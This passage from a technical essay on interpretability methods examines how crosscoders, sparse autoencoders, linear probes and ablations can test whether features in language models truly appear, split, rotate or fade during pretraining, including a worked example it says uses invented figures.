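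The larger crosscoder's 92% explained variance warrants particular caution because the crosscoder has almost as many parameters (1.21 billion) as the 32 matrices have numbers (1.24 billion). He et al. also measured explained variance on the same rows they used for fitting, so the score doesn't show whether the crosscoder captured structure that many tokens share or details of individual rows.

When weights reconstructed by the smaller crosscoder replaced the real ones, the final model's loss on new text rose by 3.76 nats per token, mostly because the scores had the wrong scale. A reconstruction can therefore explain 77.6% of the variance and still make the model predict text very badly.

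### Checkpoints left out of the fit

Pythia has 122 checkpoints that the crosscoder never used, and He and colleagues tested it on eight of them. For each one, they built an encoder and decoder by mixing those of the two neighbouring fitted checkpoints. With neighbours at steps $t_-$ and $t_+$, the later one gets a weight of

$$\eta = \frac{\log(1+t) - \log(1+t_-)}{\log(1+t_+) - \log(1+t_-)}$$

Step 10,000 lies between the fitted checkpoints at steps 9,000 and 14,000, so its encoder and decoder are weighted averages of theirs, with 76% of the weight on the earlier checkpoint and 24% on the later one. For the smaller Pythia-160M crosscoder, explained variance stayed within 1.1 percentage points of the level at fitted checkpoints in all eight cases.

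This is good evidence that the crosscoder didn't just memorise 32 unrelated matrices, but the test is easy. All eight checkpoints come from step 10,000 or later, when the weights change slowly and most of the apparent births and deaths have already occurred. The shared activations also still use the token's rows from all 32 fitted checkpoints. Mixing the neighbouring weights directly, without any dictionary, gave a better reconstruction than the crosscoder did.

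### Repeated fits and different settings

Five crosscoders with different seeds had nearly identical explained variance and density. He and colleagues also sorted the latents by how their decoder norms changed. Early-decaying latents are strong at the start and weaker later, late-emerging ones do the reverse, and persistent ones stay fairly strong throughout. The shares of each kind varied by about one percentage point or less across seeds, but they changed enormously with the sparsity weight. These are the results for crosscoders with 8,192 latents:

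| Sparsity weight | Active latents per row | Explained variance | Early-decaying | Persistent | Late-emerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 204 | 78% | 46% | under 1% | 53% |
| 1.0 | 58 | 63% | 28% | 43% | 28% |
| 1.35 | 38 | 58% | 18% | 67% | 15% |
| 1.8 | 23 | 53% | 7% | 83% | 10% |

Every row of the table uses the same weights, yet almost every latent seems to be born or to die with one setting, while most of them last with another. Agreement between seeds therefore can't validate a count of births, because all the seeds share whatever bias the settings introduce. As with Stecher and colleagues' repeated runs, similar totals also don't show that the seeds found the same latents.

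The penalty itself may explain some of this. Let $q_i$ be roughly the share of all token and checkpoint combinations for which latent *i* is active. Its penalty is proportional to

$$q_i\left(1 + \frac{q_i}{0.01}\right)$$

A latent that is active for 2% of the combinations has a penalty of 0.06. If two latents replace it, one for the first half of the checkpoints and one for the second, each has a *q* of 1% and their penalties add up to 0.04, so splitting a lasting feature over time lowers the penalty by a third. The reduction is smaller when latents are active more rarely, as they are at high sparsity weights, which fits the pattern in the table. The crosscoder penalty in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* doesn't favor splitting in this way, because it treats each checkpoint separately.

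The choice of checkpoints matters as much. In the main crosscoder for Pythia-1B, 24.1% of latents were early-decaying. When He and colleagues fitted another crosscoder to 32 checkpoints starting at step 256, the share fell to 0.02%. Ignoring the earlier checkpoints in the original crosscoder's results left the share at 25.4%, so most of the apparent decay depends on having fitted the dictionary to nearly random weights. These latents may describe the initial random values, which training then overwrites, in which case the model lost no meaningful features.

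### Testing whether changes coincide

He and colleagues get a more stable result by asking when the whole set of latents changes most. For each of the 31 intervals between checkpoints, they calculate six measures:

- how much the decoder norms change
- how much the latents' activation rates change
- how far the decoder directions rotate
- how much their similarity to the final directions changes
- how many of the strongest latents are replaced
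- how many latents reach their peak norm

They add up each measure over a window of training steps, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and take the geometric mean of the six. This score is high only if all six measures are fairly high in the same window.

Even unrelated curves sometimes peak together, so the researchers compare the score with a circular-shift null. They slide each of the six curves along the series by its own random amount, and values pushed off the end reappear at the beginning. Each curve keeps its shape but loses its alignment with the others. They repeat this 200 times and calculate

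$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shifted scores at least as high}}{201}$$

The smallest possible *p*-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B both reached it for the window from step 512 to about step 1,600. The same window had a *p*-value of 0.04 in Pythia-6.9B. Of 21 crosscoders for Pythia models, 20 gave this window, including those whose shares of persistent latents differed widely. In OLMo-2-7B, the best window was later and had a *p*-value of 0.12, so it didn't stand out from the shifted curves.

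The null rests on an assumption that training violates. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020) proves that a related test is reliable if at least one of the two series is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour stays the same over time. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026) similarly notes that circular shifts give valid *p*-values only if shifting wouldn't matter under the null hypothesis. But almost everything in a model changes fastest early in training. Six measures could all peak early for that reason alone, and shifting their peaks into late training makes this alignment look rarer than it is.

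The measures all come from one dictionary, so they aren't independent evidence. A latent's decoder norm helps determine whether the latent passes the gate, so norms and activation rates will tend to change together. He et al. also picked the best of 24 overlapping windows. If the *p*-value applies only to the chosen window, the result for Pythia-6.9B is weak.

The early change itself is convincing because it also appears without a dictionary. He and colleagues trained classifiers directly on the rows of Pythia-160M's output weights to recognise 35 categories of words, such as nouns for animals. Median accuracy rose from 50% (chance) to 87% at the end of training, and all 35 categories had become recognisable by step 1,000.

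None of this shows when a particular latent forms. At most 2% of latents in the Pythia crosscoders reach their peak norm inside the selected window, which is mainly when latents that peaked earlier decline. A latent could also form at step 50,000 without affecting the window's score.

Running the test on single latents wouldn't help much. A test of whether one latent's norm changed at the same time as the rows in general would have only 31 alignments, one per interval, so the *p*-value couldn't fall below 1/31, or about 0.03. Roughly 800 of the 24,576 latents could reach that value by chance. Neighbouring intervals also tend to have similar values, so small shifts leave the curves almost aligned. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) found that this makes circular shifts impractical for short recordings of brain activity.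 Even a perfect test of timing couldn't rule out that the latent had split from an older one.

### Why activations may behave differently

Output weights are an unusually easy case for a dictionary because there are only 50,304 rows, so a crosscoder can go through all of them 300 times. Ge and colleagues fitted their crosscoders to activations from 800 million tokens, still only a sample of the text the model could process. A rare feature might hardly occur in such a sample, and a different sample might produce different latents. Weights don't have this sampling noise, so the only randomness comes from training the dictionary.

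The advantage in density may not carry over to activations, where Ge and colleagues' crosscoders had about as many active latents at each checkpoint as separate SAEs did. The main dictionaries of He and colleagues had no dead latents, while *Crosscoding Through Time* reports more dead latents in activation crosscoders when the checkpoints are further apart in training.

A row also doesn't change with context. "Bug" has the same row in a sentence about insects as in one about software, and only the hidden state differs. A crosscoder for output weights can show that the row contains both meanings, but not whether the model has begun to distinguish them in context. Many of the features whose emergence researchers want to date depend on context in this way.

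Just before the unembedding matrix, the model multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. If training doubled one coordinate's gain and bias and halved the matching entry in every row of the matrix, the model's scores would be exactly the same, but the rows would point in new directions. A latent's decoder direction could therefore change even if the model's behavior did not.

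He and colleagues didn't test warm starts, so their comparison can't rank all three ways of following latents. Output weights would be convenient for testing warm starts, because an SAE with 8,192 latents is small and a null step could use the same rows as the previous round of training. Any drift in that step would then come from the optimizer and the order of the rows.

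## Testing one apparent birth and one apparent death

Finding out whether a particular latent reflects a new feature requires tests on the latent itself, because the no-change baseline can't show this. The example here uses an invented model with invented figures. The model has 1,024 numbers per activation vector, and its checkpoints at steps 20,000 (A) and 40,000 (B) each have a dictionary of 16,384 latents. One latent at B responds to "charge", "sentence" and "appeal" in their legal senses and has no match in the dictionary for A.

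### How easily an SAE misses the latent

The SAE for A may have missed the latent because of its random seed. To see how likely that is, the researcher trains more SAEs on B and estimates the latent's reappearance probability *p*, the share of them that contain a match. If the feature already existed at A and was as easy to find there, the chance that *n* independent SAEs on A would all miss it is

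$$(1-p)^n$$

With *p* at 0.95, one SAE on A has a 5% chance of missing the latent without any change in the model. That may be acceptable for a single latent chosen in advance, but a dictionary of 16,384 such latents would produce about 819 false births. With *p* at 0.3, five SAEs on A would still all miss the latent 17% of the time. The table shows how many SAEs on A it takes to bring the chance of a false birth down to 5% or less:

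| *p* | For one latent | For any of 16,384 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.30 | 9 | 36 |

In the GPT-2 dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues trained, which also had 16,384 latents, *p* averaged about 0.75. At that average, comparing one dictionary with another would give about 4,100 false births. Most would come from unstable latents. If half the latents had a *p* of 0.95 and half had 0.3, the less stable half would produce 93% of the false births. An unmatched latent therefore needs its own estimate of *p*, because the dictionary's average is probably too high for it.

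Suppose that 19 of 20 additional SAEs on B contain the legal latent, while none of five SAEs on A does. The estimate of *p* is 0.95, but with only 20 SAEs the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.78. At 0.78, all five SAEs on A would miss the latent only about 0.05% of the time. This is strong evidence if the researcher chose the latent beforehand. If the researcher chose it as the most striking of 16,384 candidates, about eight others like it could turn up by chance.

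Ruling out every false birth may be stricter than necessary. The researcher could instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported births that are false. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) limits this rate in the related problem of finding which latents in one SAE really help to predict a label. It first keeps only the latents with the highest average activation. That would be a poor filter for births, because a new feature may be weak or rare at first.

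The formula assumes that the SAEs on A miss the latent independently. If they all train on the same text, all five could miss a property that rarely occurs in it. Gerasimov and colleagues even trained their SAEs on the same data in the same order, so their values of *p* reflect only differences in the starting weights. Training each SAE on a different sample of the same kind of text would make the assumption safer.

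The formula also uses one *p* for both checkpoints, but the researcher can't measure the legal latent's *p* at A, where it is missing. As a partial check, the researcher can take latents that both checkpoints have, with similar activation rates, and see whether they reappear as often among the SAEs on A as among those on B. This matters most when A is an early checkpoint, since few latents are stable in an untrained model. In a warm-started chain, null steps replace the extra seeds.

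### The same content under another description

If the feature's direction rotated between A and B, a search by decoder direction could miss the feature even if every SAE on A contains it. The researcher should therefore also search by activation correlation.

Two latents with similar activations may still do different things, so it helps to compare their effects as well. Suvorikova and colleagues remove each latent's contribution and record how the model's output changes. If the later layers respond linearly, the similarity of two latents' effects is

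$$s_{\text{effect}} = s_{\text{activation}} \cdot \cos(J d,\, J d')$$

The matrix *J* turns a small change at this layer into a change in the output. Suvorikova and colleagues compare latents within one model, but a comparison across checkpoints would have to use each checkpoint's own *J* for its directions, because the later layers change too. Suppose a latent at A has an activation similarity of 0.9 with the legal latent, and the cosine between their effects is 0.95. The product, 0.86, would be good evidence that they are one feature that rotated, even if their decoder directions were at right angles.

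Splitting is harder to find because no single latent at A has to resemble the legal one closely. Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport, a method for moving a quantity from one set of places to another over the least total distance. Here the quantity is each latent's share of the dictionary's total squared activation, and latents with similar activations count as close together. In their small story model, two latents from different seeds both responded mainly to "mom", "dad" and "my". The method moved 98.75% of one latent's share to the other, but this made up only 54.76% of the other's share. The larger latent seems to cover nearly everything the smaller one does, and more. If the legal latent had a larger partner like this at A, a split would explain it better than a birth.

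The method always assigns a latent's whole share to other latents, so even a completely new feature is matched with some. The researcher should count only the part that goes to latents above a chosen similarity. Weak latents also need more caution than strong ones. In GPT-2, Pythia-160M and a larger story model, the weakest latents together supplied 10% of the squared activation but accounted for 28% to 40% of the disagreement between seeds. A newly formed feature may well be among these weak latents.

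The SAEs on A might also have absorbed the legal meaning into latents for individual words, such as one for "charge" as a criminal accusation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35 across a large set of dictionaries, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. Latents at A that activate on a single word, and only in its legal sense, would be evidence of absorption.

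Finally, the legal direction could lie in the span of several latents at A without matching any of them. One test is to project it onto the span of the 20 latents at A that are most active on the legal uses. Twenty random directions would capture about 2% of its squared length, so 60% would be far above chance. Projecting it onto the span of the whole dictionary would not test this, because 16,384 directions normally span all 1,024 dimensions.

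### Reading the activations directly

If none of these searches finds a counterpart, the feature could still exist at A in a direction that the SAEs left out. A linear probe avoids this problem by using A's raw activations. The researcher collects the tokens where the latent is active at B, adds other uses of the same words, and trains the probe on A's activations for the same text to distinguish the two groups.

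The latent's activity provides only provisional labels, because absorption can keep the latent from firing on some inputs that it should cover. In an example from *Tree SAE* (2026), a latent for female names doesn't fire on "Lily", so a probe trained on its activity would be trained to classify "Lily" as not a female name.

The probe could also succeed just by recognising words. If "appeal" is usually legal in the sample and "charge" usually isn't, the word alone gives much of the answer. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained probes at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M to predict from the text before a verb whether the verb would be singular or plural. Accuracy reached about 93%, but a baseline that used only the last token before the verb scored 84.7%, and always choosing the more common answer scored 66.9%.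 A single token was therefore enough to get about two thirds of the probe's advantage over guessing.

Wang and colleagues correct for memorisation by training a second probe on random labels, one for each word, and subtracting its score. This doesn't remove real associations between words and the property, and it can make the result hard to interpret. For two measures of sentence structure, the corrected score was negative at every checkpoint because the probes could decode a word's identity more easily than its place in the sentence. The score still rose during training, so it could help date a change but not show whether the information was present. For the legal senses, a simpler control is to include equal numbers of legal and other uses of each word, so that the word alone predicts the answer only half the time.

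An untrained model is another control, since even random weights mix information from nearby words. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) tests whether probes can read geometric constraints from eight language models. On one of its two tasks, the probes scored 0.718 to 0.739 on the trained models and 0.676 to 0.690 on models with random weights, so training raised the scores very little.

A failed probe doesn't prove that the feature is absent either. According to *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), superposition can make a linear probe fail even when the representation is linear. The researcher should at least confirm that the same probe, trained on the same number of examples, works at B.

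Suppose the legal probe scores 58% at step 0, 88% at A and 93% at B. The model could already distinguish most legal uses at A, so the information didn't first appear between A and B. A score of 60% at A would have supported a birth.

### From readable to used

The model may still have changed by starting to use the information. To test this, the researcher removes it from the activations and measures the effect on the model's predictions. Let *u* be the probe's direction, scaled to length one, and $\bar{x}$ the average activation. The edited activation is

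$$x' = x - \big(u \cdot (x - \bar{x})\big)\,u$$

This edit sets the activation's component along *u* to its average and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose it raises the loss on the words after a legal use by 0.20 nats at B but only 0.01 at A, and removing a random direction raises the loss by 0.01 at both. The information was probably already in the activations by step 20,000, and the model came to rely on it over the next 20,000 steps. Step 40,000 would then be the wrong date for the feature's birth, even though the model's use of the feature did change.

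Wang and colleagues found a similar delay in Pythia-410M. The probe for verb number improved fastest around step 297, while the model's accuracy on verb agreement improved fastest around step 1,414. The true delay may be shorter, because the probe beat the last-token baseline only after roughly 1,000 steps, so some of its early improvement could have come from associations with single words.

If removing the direction has no effect, the model may be using the same information from another direction. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the features responsible for a probe's score are mostly different from those that drive the model's output. The researcher can remove the first direction, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe works. Because removing any direction does some damage, the control should remove the same number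 of random directions.

Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, measured the use of many components at once. At eight checkpoints of seven language models, they divided the activations into components using four classical methods instead of SAEs. They gave each component a weight between 0 and 1, then ran the model on the weighted reconstruction. The total weight was typically 73% of its maximum when they chose the weights to reproduce the activations, but 6.6% was enough when they chose them to preserve the model's predictions. At 6.6%, accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points, although the reconstruction missed about 96% of the variance in the activations.

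A feature can therefore matter to the model's predictions while contributing almost nothing to the reconstruction an SAE is trained to improve. Bernas and colleagues don't follow individual components between checkpoints, and they warn against reading their results as the dates when particular concepts appeared. Their method could show how much of A's activations the model needs, but not when the legal feature formed.

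### An apparent death

Suppose a latent at A responds to words inside an open quotation, and the dictionary for B has no match. The researcher runs the tests in the other direction, estimating *p* from SAEs on A, looking for the latent in several SAEs on B, and searching B for rotated, split or absorbed versions. If neither search finds a match, the feature may be gone, weaker, or still present but no longer used.

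*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases for networks that learn one task after another. It treats a feature as a vector that further training can shorten or rotate. The feature has faded if its vector gets shorter, and vanished if the vector shrinks to zero. If the vector rotates towards other features, it overlaps with them and becomes harder to read separately. Later layers can also lose a feature that is still easy to read if they keep reading its old direction. Masip and colleagues call this readout misalignment.

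To measure how cleanly a layer represents a feature, they use the quantity that Ge and colleagues call dimensionality. Two features of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.6 each score 0.74. If one fades to half its length, its score falls to 0.41 and the other's rises to 0.92. But a feature at right angles to all the others keeps a score of 1 however much it fades, so the researcher also needs to measure its length.

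In one simulation, performance on earlier tasks fell by 26%, but the accuracy of a linear probe fell by only 12%, so much of the apparent forgetting was a failure to read information that was still there. A feature can also seem to be forgotten because it has become stronger. In another simulation, the feature vectors grew about 44% longer and the probe's accuracy barely fell, but performance still fell by 21% because the old readers were calibrated to the shorter vectors.

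For the quotation feature, three measurements at B help to tell the cases apart:

| State of the feature at B | New probe trained at B | Probe from A, reused at B | Effect of removing the direction found at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gone | No better than on an untrained model | Fails | None |
| Weaker | Works, perhaps less well | Gives weaker scores | Smaller than at A |
| Rotated, and later layers have followed | Works | Fails | About the same as at A |
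| Present but unused | Works | Works or fails | None |

Suppose the new probe is 95% accurate, the probe from A is 52% accurate, and removing the new direction makes the model about as bad at predicting closing quotation marks as removing the old direction did at A. Then the feature has rotated, and the later layers now use the new direction. The feature appeared to die because it was matched by direction.

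The claim in the last row of the table is the hardest to establish. In Wang and colleagues' study, Pythia-410M's predictions came closest to plain token frequencies at step 256 and then moved away from them, but probes could still read those frequencies from the activations. The model may have stopped using this information, or it may still have been combining it with context. Wang and colleagues also measured how much of the loss gradient lies along a probe's directions, compared with chance and with a control probe. For token frequency, this measure had more than one peak during training in three quarters of the layers, which suggests the loss became sensitive to those directions again. Wang and colleagues caution that the measure doesn't establish that the model uses the information. Only removing the information would establish that.

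Readout misalignment is probably less common in pretraining than in Masip and colleagues' setting. Their networks had a separate output for each task, which stopped training when that task ended and so couldn't adjust if a feature later moved. In pretraining, all the layers keep training together on the same mixture of text.

Fading may be more relevant, but it is easy to misdiagnose with a crosscoder. Masip and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on five pairs of image classes in turn and used a crosscoder to track its features. The features' decoder norms fell as the model learned new tasks. When the researchers built new classifiers from the current decoder vectors, accuracy recovered for the first task but barely for the others, so they concluded that fading was the main cause of forgetting. But the crosscoder's penalty also shortens decoder vectors and could have exaggerated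 the fading. Latent scaling, or a probe on the raw activations, would show how much of each feature was left.
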